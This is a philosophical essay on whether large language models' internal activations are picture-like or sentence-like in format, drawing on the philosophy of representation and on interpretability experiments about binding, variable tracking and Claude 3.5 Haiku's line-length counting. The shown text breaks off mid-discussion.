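# Do Large Language Models Represent Iconically or Discursively? The Views and the Experiments That Could Test Them

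## What iconic and discursive formats are, and what in a language model could have one

Large language models are artificial neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many now accept images as well as text. A model computes many numbers between its input and its output. Researchers treat some of these as representations, meaning internal states that stand for something, such as the subject of a sentence or the position of a piece on a game board. If models have such states, we can ask what kind of representations they are.

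Philosophers of mind distinguish iconic representations, which work somewhat as pictures do, from discursive ones, which work somewhat as sentences do. For about fifty years, they and psychologists have argued over which of these the human mind uses, and where. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, while the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that people use inner pictures when they visualise something. The same question now arises for language models. Their training on sentences does not answer it, because a system could learn from sentences without having anything built like a sentence inside it.

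### Content, vehicle and format

A photograph of a tiger asleep in long grass and the sentence "A tiger is asleep in the long grass" share much of their content, which is what a representation is about or says. The photograph has more content, such as the number of visible stripes and the angle of the tail. The two also differ in their vehicles, the physical or computational states that carry content. The photograph's vehicle is a pattern of dye on paper, and the sentence's is a row of ink marks. In a brain, the vehicle would be a pattern of neural firing, and in a language model it would be a pattern of numbers.

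Format is the general type of structure that a vehicle has. Quilty-Dunn notes in *Perceptual Pluralism*, a paper on human perception, that "brown cow" and "large yawning tiger" differ in structure but share a format, since both are English phrases. A photograph of a tiger has a different format. Format does not depend on material, so a sentence about a tiger has the same format in chalk as on a screen. Quilty-Dunn compares formats to languages because representations in different formats usually cannot combine. Adding a strip of the photograph to the sentence does not make a longer sentence unless there is already a convention for mixing the two.

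Format matters because a representation has its causal effects through its vehicle. Its content may be something abstract, such as a set of possible situations, but the structure of the vehicle affects what a system can compute with it and how easily. Balog (2009) gives an example in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*. Suppose someone wants to know whether any member of the Yale philosophy department has red hair. Checking a written list of members and their hair colours generally takes longer the more names there are. With a group photograph, they can lay a filter over the print that lets through only reddish light, and the check takes about as long for twenty-five philosophers as for five. Balog notes, however, that the filter finds reddish hair without picking out individuals, which finding red-haired *people* would require.

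Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, grants that an extremely long sentence could give the colour of every point in a picture, which would let a reader rebuild it. But Camp concludes that questions about format concern how a whole representational system works: how its users get information out, what other representations the system can produce, and what else changes when one mark changes. You therefore can't determine a representation's format just by listing the information it carries or inspecting its marks. For example, a computer stores a digital photograph as a string of numbers, but the software that crops, blurs and rotates it processes it as a picture.

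### What makes a representation iconic

Fodor proposed a test that he called the picture principle. Balog quotes it from his 2007 paper: if P is a picture of X, then "parts of P are pictures of ...". If you tear the photograph of the tiger in two, one piece shows the head and the other the hindquarters, and if you tear the head in two, each piece shows part of the head. A strip torn from the sentence, such as "ger is asl", represents nothing, and any meaning a fragment does have is accidental. Balog's example is "There were twelve apostles", which contains "post" but has nothing to do with posts.

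A sentence can be correctly divided only in certain places. "A tiger is asleep" divides into "a tiger" and "is asleep", each of which makes its own contribution to the sentence and can appear in others. Fodor called such a division a canonical decomposition, and he held that icons have none, because no way of cutting up a picture is more correct than any other. He inferred that a picture doesn't single out one description of what it shows. A photograph of three giraffes in the veldt also shows a family of giraffes and an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. The phrase "three giraffes in the veldt" selects one of these descriptions, and a mind needs the concepts *three* and *giraffe* to use the phrase, though not to take the photograph.

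Fodor's claim that pictures lack privileged parts is disputed. The Brains Blog's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023) discusses a book by the philosopher Piotr Kozak and agrees with him that Fodor was wrong. Its example is a seventeenth-century portrait of Saint Augustine. A viewer may recognise nothing in an arbitrary slice of the canvas, and on this view such a slice represents nothing, much like a random string of letters. Pictures would then have good and bad cuts, determined by how human perception separates objects from one another. This is a fair objection to the claim that every cut will do, but pictures and sentences still differ in how much their parts depend on context. The word "tiger" brings much the same meaning to every sentence that contains it, while what a patch of paint represents depends on the picture around it. Balog's example is the patch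 that stands for Judas's eyes in Leonardo's *Last Supper*. A matching patch elsewhere could be a marking on a snake.

Quilty-Dunn's account of the iconic does not depend on how that dispute comes out. It has two marks:

- Parts of an icon correspond to parts of what it represents.
- Each of those parts encodes several properties at once.

The patch of the photograph that shows the tiger's left ear gives the ear's shape, colour, texture and position together, and no smaller piece of the patch gives the colour alone. In the sentence, the word "asleep" gives the animal's state but not its shape, its position or which animal it is. A discursive representation has separable parts like this, each of which can stand for a single individual or property and recombine with others.

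Quilty-Dunn acknowledges that both marks have limits. Correspondence between parts holds only down to some grain, perhaps the pixel, since a single molecule of dye represents nothing. Distances in a picture usually track distances in the scene, but in a photograph taken straight down from the rim of the Grand Canyon, two neighbouring spots may represent the photographer's feet and the canyon floor far below. More importantly, he offers the marks as features of paradigm cases, explicitly not as a definition. He thinks iconicity is a natural psychological kind, and that research on perception and imagery will have to establish what it is. The marks therefore need some care when applied to a language model, because a state that lacks one of them might still resemble a picture in the ways that matter for computation.

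### Maps and thermometers

An ordinary town map has features of both a text and a picture, which makes it awkward for the view that every representation is either a picture or a sentence. Like a text, it has reusable symbols, such as the sign that marks every petrol station. These symbols can be as arbitrary as words, and often they are words. But the map's layout works like a picture's, because the spatial relations among the signs stand for the spatial relations among the buildings.

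Camp argues that maps are a format of their own. In her view, sentence-like structure typically combines a small number of discrete elements, allows almost any combination of them, gives them different roles, and can operate on its own results, so that clauses nest inside clauses. Maps do little of this. Placing a sign on a map always means that the thing is *here*, whereas a sentence can describe a tiger as here, hungry, or extinct. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" use the same words but mean different things, and Camp could not construct a map in which the order of combination alone changed the meaning. A map also cannot state that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun. At best it can show particular red-shirted gun-carriers in particular places.

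Maps also have strengths that sentences lack. Once the post office, the park and the grocery store are on the map, so is every spatial relation among them. A list of sentences giving each one's coordinates would require the reader to work those relations out. Empty space can carry information too: on a published map for navigation, people usually take a bare patch to mean that there is nothing of the relevant kind there. (For a sketch of the way to a party, as Camp notes, the presumption is much weaker.)

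In a rival analysis, Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, and separately Ian Pratt, have treated the signs on a map as predicates that apply to locations, which would make maps sentence-like after all. Camp accepts that these theories are largely right about what makes a map true, but she objects that they do not explain maps' peculiar limits and strengths. If format is a matter of how a system works, explaining those seems a better test of a theory than getting the truth conditions right. Camp's 2018 paper deals only with physical maps, but her earlier *Thinking with maps* (2007) asked whether thought could take place in maps. The mental maps that mammals use to navigate are still under discussion, and Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that they are unlike beliefs and do not consist of concepts.

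A thermometer is a difficult case for another reason. The height of its column varies with the temperature, so it represents one quantity with another, which makes it analogue. The philosopher Corey Maley bases a general account of analogue representation on this sort of covariation. But a thermometer is hardly a picture, because the lower half of the column does not represent half of the temperature, and the whole column represents only one property, while a patch of a photograph represents several. It is not discursive either, because it has no constituents to recombine.

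Some writers would still call it iconic. Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, counts thermometers, dials, diagrams and pictures as one family because a general rule connects each sign with what it means. He imagines a dial that shows how much water is in a tank, from 0 to 4 gallons. In one system, the number of gallons is the dial's angle divided by 45, so someone who has learned the readings for 0 and 45 degrees can work out the reading for 90. In another, a die roll determines which amount goes with each angle, so the user has to memorise the list. Only the first system is iconic in Greenberg's sense. He also finds little consensus among the many proposals about what iconicity is.

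When studying language models, it helps to distinguish "analogue" from "iconic". Quilty-Dunn suggests that one might treat an icon as a collection of points, each with values on several analogue scales, such as hue, brightness and position. A thermometer has only one such scale. If some quantity inside a model rises steadily with, for instance, the size of the numbers in its input, the model has something like a thermometer. Showing that it has something like a picture would take much more evidence.

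### From text to activations

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "-ing". The model then assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which at this stage is much the same wherever the token occurs. A series of layers then refines these vectors. Most language models are transformers, whose central mechanism is attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted blend of information from other tokens in the passage, giving more weight to those that matter most in context. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "The student chose the class because it was easy." Attention lets information from "class" reach the vector at "it", so later layers can treat the two as connected.

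Each layer reads from the vector at each token position and adds its result to it. This running vector is the residual stream. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) puts its length in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token, though the exact size is not public. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these calculations. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations, and they change with every input.

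Three things in this process can have a format, and it is easy to confuse them.

A model's input can be iconic or discursive. An experimenter can present the tiger as a photograph or as a sentence, but the model turns both into vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe models that place text and images in a single vector space, where a photograph and a fitting caption lie close together. An image input therefore does not guarantee that the model's internal representations are picture-like. Likewise, people may form a mental image when they read a description, or put a scene into words when they see it.

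The model's written reasoning also has a format. Many current models write intermediate text, often called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and where that text is English it is discursive. The model uses this text as input for its next steps, much as a person uses scratch paper, but the text is poor evidence about the states that produced it. Chalmers describes such text as often unfaithful to a model's internal processes and probably very incomplete. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical steps.

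That leaves the activations, and the debate is about their format. Activations are vectors, which Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast with the discrete symbols that older AI programs manipulated by explicit rules. In a language model, tokens that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way that words are. But this doesn't settle their format, because Camp's point about marks applies here too. A list of numbers can function as a picture, as the digital photograph does, and it could also function as a sentence, if separate components of it stood for separate things and the model could recombine them.

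Balog raised a further difficulty about brains. The picture principle refers to parts, and the parts of a painting are obvious. But a mental representation is an event in the brain, and it is implausible that every arbitrary chunk of that event represents a part of the scene. Someone has to specify which parts count, and Balog says she does not know how. The choice is at least as wide for a language model, where a "part" might be a single number, a direction in the space of vectors, the whole vector at one token position, or a pattern across many positions. Fodor's test cannot be applied until someone chooses. Accounts that define format by the computations a system actually performs offer one way to choose.

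### How researchers find representations in activations

All of this assumes that language models represent something, which some writers dispute. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Lisa Titus has argued that sensitivity to statistical patterns explains the models' behavior better than sensitivity to meaning does.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends the assumption against the view that models merely memorise text and look up likely continuations. On this account, an internal state R represents a feature *z* if four conditions hold: R carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets the second condition for someone who can navigate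 with it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk.

The information in the first condition is mutual information, which for R and *z* is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

Here H(z) is the initial uncertainty about *z*, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If *z* is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and both are equally common, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if knowing the state of R removes all of that uncertainty, and zero if R is independent of the subject's number.

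Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small predictor trained to read one feature from a model's activations. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, they would feed the model many sentences with subjects known to be singular or plural, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers have to test that by changing the activations. When they erase the information about number, models get worse at matching verbs to subjects, for example at continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

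Activation patching is a more selective kind of interference. Researchers replace some of the activations from one run of the model with those from another, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Chalmers describes a well-known case from 2022. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations a few at a time to find which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from those just before the output, the activations that mattered most were in a middle layer.

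The team could edit that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome and gave travel advice to match. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact. The failure is also weak evidence about format, because we would expect a sentence-like record that the tower is in Rome to produce answers in both directions. It is weak because the edit may have missed the place where the model stores the rest of the fact.

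We can find that a state carries the content *plural*, or *the Eiffel Tower is in Paris*, without knowing whether its format is iconic or discursive. Some large conclusions depend on the format. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses a theory on which a step from one mental state to another is an inference only if both states are discursive. If that theory is right and a model has no discursive states, the model makes no inferences, however good its answers are.

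The format of a model's states matters for how to read them in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what goes on inside AI systems. Chalmers wants methods that recover whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, such as belief or goal. Recovering concepts alone is not enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could have the goal of killing humans or of avoiding killing them. Some methods already assume that states have a certain structure. Jiahai Feng and colleagues, for instance, use one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country, then combine the results into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." This procedure suits states that have separable constituents.

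Chalmers would count states that work like maps, so he does not require an inner language. The contents of such states could be specified as sets of possible situations or as spatial structures, but they would be harder to list as sentences. A map with ten landmarks fixes forty-five distances between pairs, and someone who records its content in sentences has to decide which distances to include. Negation is harder still. If a state were sentence-like, an investigator who wanted to know whether the goal was to kill or not to kill could look for the constituent that stands for "not". A navigation map has no such constituent. It shows that something is absent by leaving a patch blank, and the investigator would have to know what the whole layout covers to interpret the blank.

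## The view that the representations are discursive

The simplest argument for this view is that a language model trained on sentences and no pictures would seem to have only sentences to represent things with. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield calls text-only models aphantasic, the term for people who cannot form mental images.

The argument is weak, as human vision shows. The pattern of light on the retina is about as picture-like as an input can be, yet Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) argue in *The Best Game in Town* that the visual system turns it into sentence-like records of objects. People who hold several objects in mind for a moment can forget the colour of one and still remember its orientation, and they sometimes attribute one object's features to another. We would not expect these errors if a single patch of an inner picture carried colour and orientation together.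 If the visual system can form sentence-like representations from picture-like input, a system that takes in sentences can presumably form picture-like ones.

A language model also never receives text in the form readers see. Converting words into tokens discards the shapes of the letters and the sounds of the words, and Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, think this is why ChatGPT had trouble with palindromes. Still, the model receives discrete items in a definite order, so its input keeps much of a sentence's structure. Researchers have to examine the model to find out whether that structure lasts through dozens of layers.

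### Six properties of a language of thought

A better case starts by spelling out what "sentence-like" means. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties of a language of thought, the kind of inner language that Fodor proposed:

- Discrete constituents: a writer can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the other words intact.
- Role-filler independence: "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same role of lover, whoever fills it, and John is the same constituent in either role.
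- Predicate-argument structure: the system applies a predicate to an argument to make something true or false, as in "John smokes". The structure has to be in the vehicle. A single unit that switches on whenever John smokes has the right content but no such structure.
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", so that a system can go from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" whatever A and B are about.
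- Inferential promiscuity: the system can use its representations for inference automatically and without the help of a natural language such as English.
- Abstract conceptual content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying any shape or colour.

They don't treat all six properties as necessary. A format can have more or less of each, and they claim that the properties tend to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely. They drew up the list for human and animal minds, where they think evolution would have favoured the whole cluster. Nobody has shown that training a language model favours the same cluster, so it is safer to check the properties one at a time.

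### How a vector can have constituents

Unlike a written sentence, which gives each word its own stretch of paper, a vector can have constituents without using separate numbers for each one. Paul Smolensky described a way to do this in 1990, called tensor-product binding. The system multiplies a vector for each filler by a vector for its role, then adds the results.

Take "The dog chased the cat", and suppose that

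dog = (3, 1), cat = (1, 2), agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1).

The numbers are arbitrary, except that the two role vectors are at right angles, meaning that 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. To bind the dog to the role of agent, multiply each number in "dog" by each number in "agent", and do the same for the cat and the role of patient:

dog ⊗ agent = (3×1, 3×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (3, 3, 1, 1)

cat ⊗ patient = (1×1, 1×(−1), 2×1, 2×(−1)) = (1, −1, 2, −2)

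The sum, (4, 2, 3, −1), represents the whole event. To find out who the agent was, split the sum into the pairs (4, 2) and (3, −1). Multiply each pair by the agent vector, number by number, add the two products, and divide by 2, which is the agent vector multiplied by itself in the same way:

agent: ((4 + 2)/2, (3 − 1)/2) = (3, 1), which is the dog

patient: ((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), which is the cat

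"The cat chased the dog" becomes (4, −2, 3, 1), so the scheme gives the two events different vectors. Adding only the animals' vectors would give (4, 3) for both.

Both animals contribute to all four numbers, so no number represents the dog alone. But a fixed operation recovers the dog, and a system could replace it with a horse by subtracting (3, 3, 1, 1) and adding the horse's product, without changing the cat's contribution. The dog and the cat are therefore constituents of the representation but not spatial parts of it.

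Quilty-Dunn and colleagues would not accept this, because they think tensor products only simulate the way sentences are composed, failing to preserve the identity of the original elements and so sacrificing role-filler independence. The vector for "dog", (3, 1), appears nowhere in (4, 2, 3, −1), whereas the word itself is part of the sentence. Still, (3, 1) can be recovered whichever role the dog had, and the agent vector is the same whoever fills the role. The disagreement is over whether a constituent must be present unchanged whenever the whole is present, or whether it is enough that the system can and does recover it. If format depends on what a system can do with its vehicles, recovery seems to be enough. But role vectors of two numbers allow clean recovery for only two roles, since with a third the fillers would start to interfere with one another. A vector of several thousand numbers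 has room for far more.

### How models bind attributes to entities and values to variables

Language models need not use Smolensky's scheme, but they need some way to do what it does. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where Bob lives. The pairings were made up, so the models could not have stored them in their weights and had to represent them in their activations.

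Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag to the vectors for Alice and France and a different tag to those for Bob and Thailand. It then answers by looking for the country whose tag matches the person's. For a country *a* with tag *k*, the activations would be

Γ(*a*, *k*) = f(*a*) + b(*k*),

where f(*a*) depends only on the country and b(*k*) only on the tag. If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they exchanged the people's tags as well, so that the original pairs matched again, it returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

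The tags also worked outside the task they came from. On a task with three people and three countries, where guessing is right a third of the time, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. For one question-answering task, the researchers found a different mechanism.

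The tags are not quite like words, however. Blends of two tags also work as tags, and the model confuses tags that are too close together, whereas there is no word halfway between "dog" and "cat". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports that a small part of the activations encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing that part changes which attributes the model binds to which entities. A tag that means "second in the list" is a bit like the subscript in *x*₂, which is a symbol, but also a bit like a position on a line. So a mechanism that binds separate constituents may depend on a quantity that is partly analogue.

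Variables in a computer program offer a stricter test, because the letters mean only what the program assigns to them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the network must give the value of the letter on the last line. To find *w* when *w* = *j*, *j* = *k* and *k* = 2, the network has to follow the chain from *w* to 2 and ignore other chains. It got more than 99.9% of new programs right, with chains of up to four steps.

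The researchers then looked for the digit and the letter inside the same vectors. They found ten components that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the letter. Swapping only the digit components with those from another program had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter components had it 87% of the time. This comes close to meeting the definition of a discursive representation, since one constituent can change without changing the other.

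At first the network learned only to answer with some digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned a shortcut, answering with a digit from the first or second line. It learned to follow chains much later, and it kept the first-line shortcut. In the trained network, when the answer is on the first line, the digit mostly goes straight to the end of the program without passing along the chain.

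Results from a network trained only on toy programs may not hold for one trained on ordinary text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-70B, a large open model. They gave it two complete triples of randomly chosen words and an unfinished third, all following the same pattern, either ABA ("lamp, river, lamp") or ABB ("lamp, river, river"). Associations between particular words don't help with this task, but the model still completed 95% of the triples correctly.

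They traced this to three kinds of attention head, the units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. Early heads mark a word as A or B according to which earlier word it repeats. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and late heads retrieve the word that fills that role. The researchers separated the role from the word by comparing prompts in which the same word ended a triple, once as A and once as B. Patching the relevant heads' outputs from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer required by the first prompt's pattern. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left. The role markers kept some trace of the particular word, so they were not perfectly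 abstract.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what makes a network develop such markers. They trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns. Then, at the third word of the example, they replaced the average "A" signal with the average "B" signal, or vice versa. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite pattern would require. It was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100% after training on 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% for two patterns and 95% for ten.

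Their most useful result for the question of format came from training networks on biased data, in which every token always played the same role. A network could succeed on this data by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs. The flip rate dropped from 98% to nearly zero, though accuracy on similar problems stayed close to perfect. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained this way failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on familiar problems even if only one of them represents the roles.

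Architecture mattered much less than data. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though nobody yet knows how it represents the roles. Since large models learn from extremely varied text, the importance of data gives some reason to expect role markers in them too. But the small transformers are an imperfect model of Llama. They reproduced only the heads that identify roles, and they applied the pattern by rotating the activations instead of using Llama's method.

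### Which of the six properties models have

The experiments are good evidence for discrete constituents and role-filler independence, at least in these tasks. They also show some abstract content, because "A" and "B" are roles that any word can fill. But abstract content is weaker evidence of discursive representation in a text-only model than in an animal, because a model that has never received colours or shapes as input could hardly represent bottles by how one particular bottle looks.

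The evidence for predicate-argument structure is partial. A shared tag records that Bob is paired with Thailand, but by itself it doesn't record that he lives there, or which of the two is the argument. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also want a sentence-like format to distinguish "That spherical object is red" from "That red object is spherical". Both sentences pair the same object with the same two properties, so a test of pairing can't distinguish them.

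None of these studies looked for logical operators, and their evidence for inferential promiscuity is limited. Following *w* to *j* to *k* to 2 is a simple inference that uses bound values, and tags that carry over from fruit to capital cities suggest a resource that several tasks share, but neither result shows that a model can use any of its representations in any inference. The requirement to do without natural language is awkward to apply, because a model can write out its reasoning in English and rely on that text for the logic. The binding experiments avoid this problem by testing the model's immediate answer.

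### Limited systematicity

If someone can think that John loves Mary, they can normally also think that Mary loves John. This is systematicity, and a discursive format would explain it, since both thoughts use the same constituents. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that language models fall short here. Gröndahl and colleagues doubted that transformers use variable binding, and McCoy and colleagues found limits on how systematically models put meanings together. (They also cite Colin Klein, who argues that models represent structure without having structured representations.)

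Wu and colleagues trained a transformer that binds variables, so it is hard to maintain that transformers in general can't. McCoy's evidence is harder to dismiss, although it first appeared in 2023 and concerns models that are now several generations old. Yang and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because a model's role markers keep some trace of particular words, which would make its reasoning depend partly on the subject matter. People's reasoning also depends partly on the subject matter, so uneven performance can't by itself rule out a discursive format in models unless it also rules one out in people.

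Li and Webb's biased networks suggest another explanation, which I think is more likely for large models. A network learned either roles or facts about particular tokens, depending on how varied its data were. A large model's training text is much more varied in some areas than in others, so we might expect the model to be systematic in some areas and to rely on familiar wordings in others.

### Structured representation without symbolic computation

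Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, a 2023 reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, separates two claims. The representational claim is that thought involves sentence-like structures, such as *Biden is president*, whose constituents can recombine, as in *Biden is from Delaware*. The computational claim adds that these constituents are the basic items the system computes with. In older symbolic AI programs, for example, rules applied to whole symbols, and nothing inside a symbol affected the computation.

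Chalmers accepts the representational claim about human thought but rejects the computational one. In most neural networks, the basic operations apply to individual units, which need not represent anything, so the computation takes place below the level of representation. Chalmers thinks large language models arguably combine structured representations with this kind of computation.

A discursive format requires only the representational claim, but some philosophers doubt that this claim matters much on its own. Gottlieb and colleagues say it isn't clear what sentence-like structures could do if the system never computes over them. But when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged two tags in their binding experiments, the model's answers changed places. The later layers' computation must therefore depend on the tags, even though its smallest units are the thousands of numbers that the layers multiply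 and add.

Chalmers also holds that the most interesting neural network algorithms are never just detailed implementations of symbolic ones, because a network can operate on a whole distributed representation at once, without first taking it apart. On programs where its shortcut fails, the chain-following network does something very close to looking up a variable in memory, which is a textbook symbolic operation. But the network also uses the shortcut, which is not part of that symbolic algorithm.

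### Do models only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. This isn't directly a claim about format, because they allow that a mind could associate one full sentence-like thought with another. The structure of the thoughts would then play no part in the step between them. If every step a model takes were like this, there would be little point in calling its format discursive.

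Their test is how one can change a mental transition. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk will go on feeling queasy at the smell, even after learning that poison was to blame. Explanations don't break an association. What does is extinction, which means meeting one thing repeatedly without the other, or counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to it. Their argument has two premises:

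1. If extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition and rational considerations cannot, the transition is probably associative.
2. The transitions that language models make are like this.

To support the second premise, they go through the ways to change what a model does. Further training on new text is a form of extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop continuing "sleep" with "furiously" after it has seen enough ordinary text. Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, because a low score discourages a response. Adjusting a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, doesn't act on any particular transition. The last way is chatting with the model. They concede that a model that reads 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and then completes 4 with 9 does seem to be learning, and in a way that doesn't look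 much like association.

They nevertheless deny that chatting changes a model rationally. They argue that one has to believe a reason to respond to it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a chat, so nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs or a reason on which it acts. They also consider whether a message might work rationally by directing the model's attention. On the account they use, attention can be rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so to answer this question we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

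The argument that a model forms no new beliefs because its weights are frozen is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and one would expect to find passing judgements in a model's activations. The activations contain the information that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and that information controls the answer. A driver who reads that a bridge is closed and turns round has responded to a reason, even if she has forgotten the sign by the next day. If only lasting beliefs counted, the premise would be about a model's memory and would show little about its inferences.

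They could reply that a new message changes only the model's starting point, not its transitions, but we can describe a person who hears new evidence in the same way. Their point about attention doesn't establish the premise that rational intervention does not work either. At most, it shows that we can't settle the question from the outside by chatting with the model.

Evidence from inside the models counts against the claim that models *only* associate. On their account, an associative step relies on a link already stored between two states. In Yang and colleagues' task the words are random, so no stored link between "lamp" and "river" can produce the answer. The model reaches it through each word's role in the pattern. Li and Webb's networks learned different things from the same task and training method. With biased data and a small vocabulary, they learned links between tokens and roles,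 and failed when the roles changed. With varied data, they learned the roles. Schoolchildren, similarly, can learn a rule-following procedure such as long division through drills and marks. So even if training resembles conditioning, we can't infer from this whether the transitions it produces are associative.

Part of their view could still be right. The first-line shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network looks a lot like an association, and large models probably contain many such shortcuts. Completing ABA patterns also doesn't show that a model can judge whether one claim is a good reason for another. If inference requires that judgement, as Paul Boghossian holds, the binding studies don't demonstrate inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's less demanding theory requires only discursive states and a built-in rule that applies to them because of their structure. A network that follows *w*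 to *j* to *k* to 2 comes close to meeting that standard in one narrow task.

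## The view that the representations are iconic or analogue

The case for iconic or analogue representation is that models use the distances, angles and intermediate points between activations to represent things that also come in degrees, such as lengths, numbers and positions in space. Some of the binding evidence fits this view, since blends of the tags that pair people with countries still work as tags.

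### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

The most detailed evidence comes from predicting line breaks, a task that people do by eye. Old emails, court rulings and source code often keep every line within a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this.

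Suppose the line limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. In a matching example from Gurnee and colleagues, the element is number 50 and the next word, "tin", fits. The model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths, so it has to count the characters so far, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

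The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku was predicting the line breaks in the right places with high probability. The researchers then averaged the early residual stream over all tokens that came 1 character into a line, 2 characters in, and so on up to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, a bit like a helix, with neighbouring counts close together. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the character count, fixes a position on it.

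The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 41 distinguishable from 42 and still reach 150, and transformers handle such a wide range of values badly. A separate dimension for each count would take 150 dimensions. The curve also has the advantage that the model can rotate it.

A circle shows why this helps. Place each count *i* at an angle of 2*i* degrees, and place each line width *k* on the same circle at 2*k* degrees. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding the products, after passing each through its own learned weights. Suppose those weights turn the count forward by 10 degrees, which is worth five characters. The comparison then gives

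cos(2*k* − 2*i* − 10),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *k* − *i* = 5. At 45 characters into a 50-character line the result is 1, and at 20 characters it is cos 50°, or about 0.64. The same head works for a 100-character line, where the peak comes at 95. If counts and widths lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them. Then 45 characters into a 50-character line would give 2,250, and 45 into a 140-character line would give 6,300, although the second line has far more room left.

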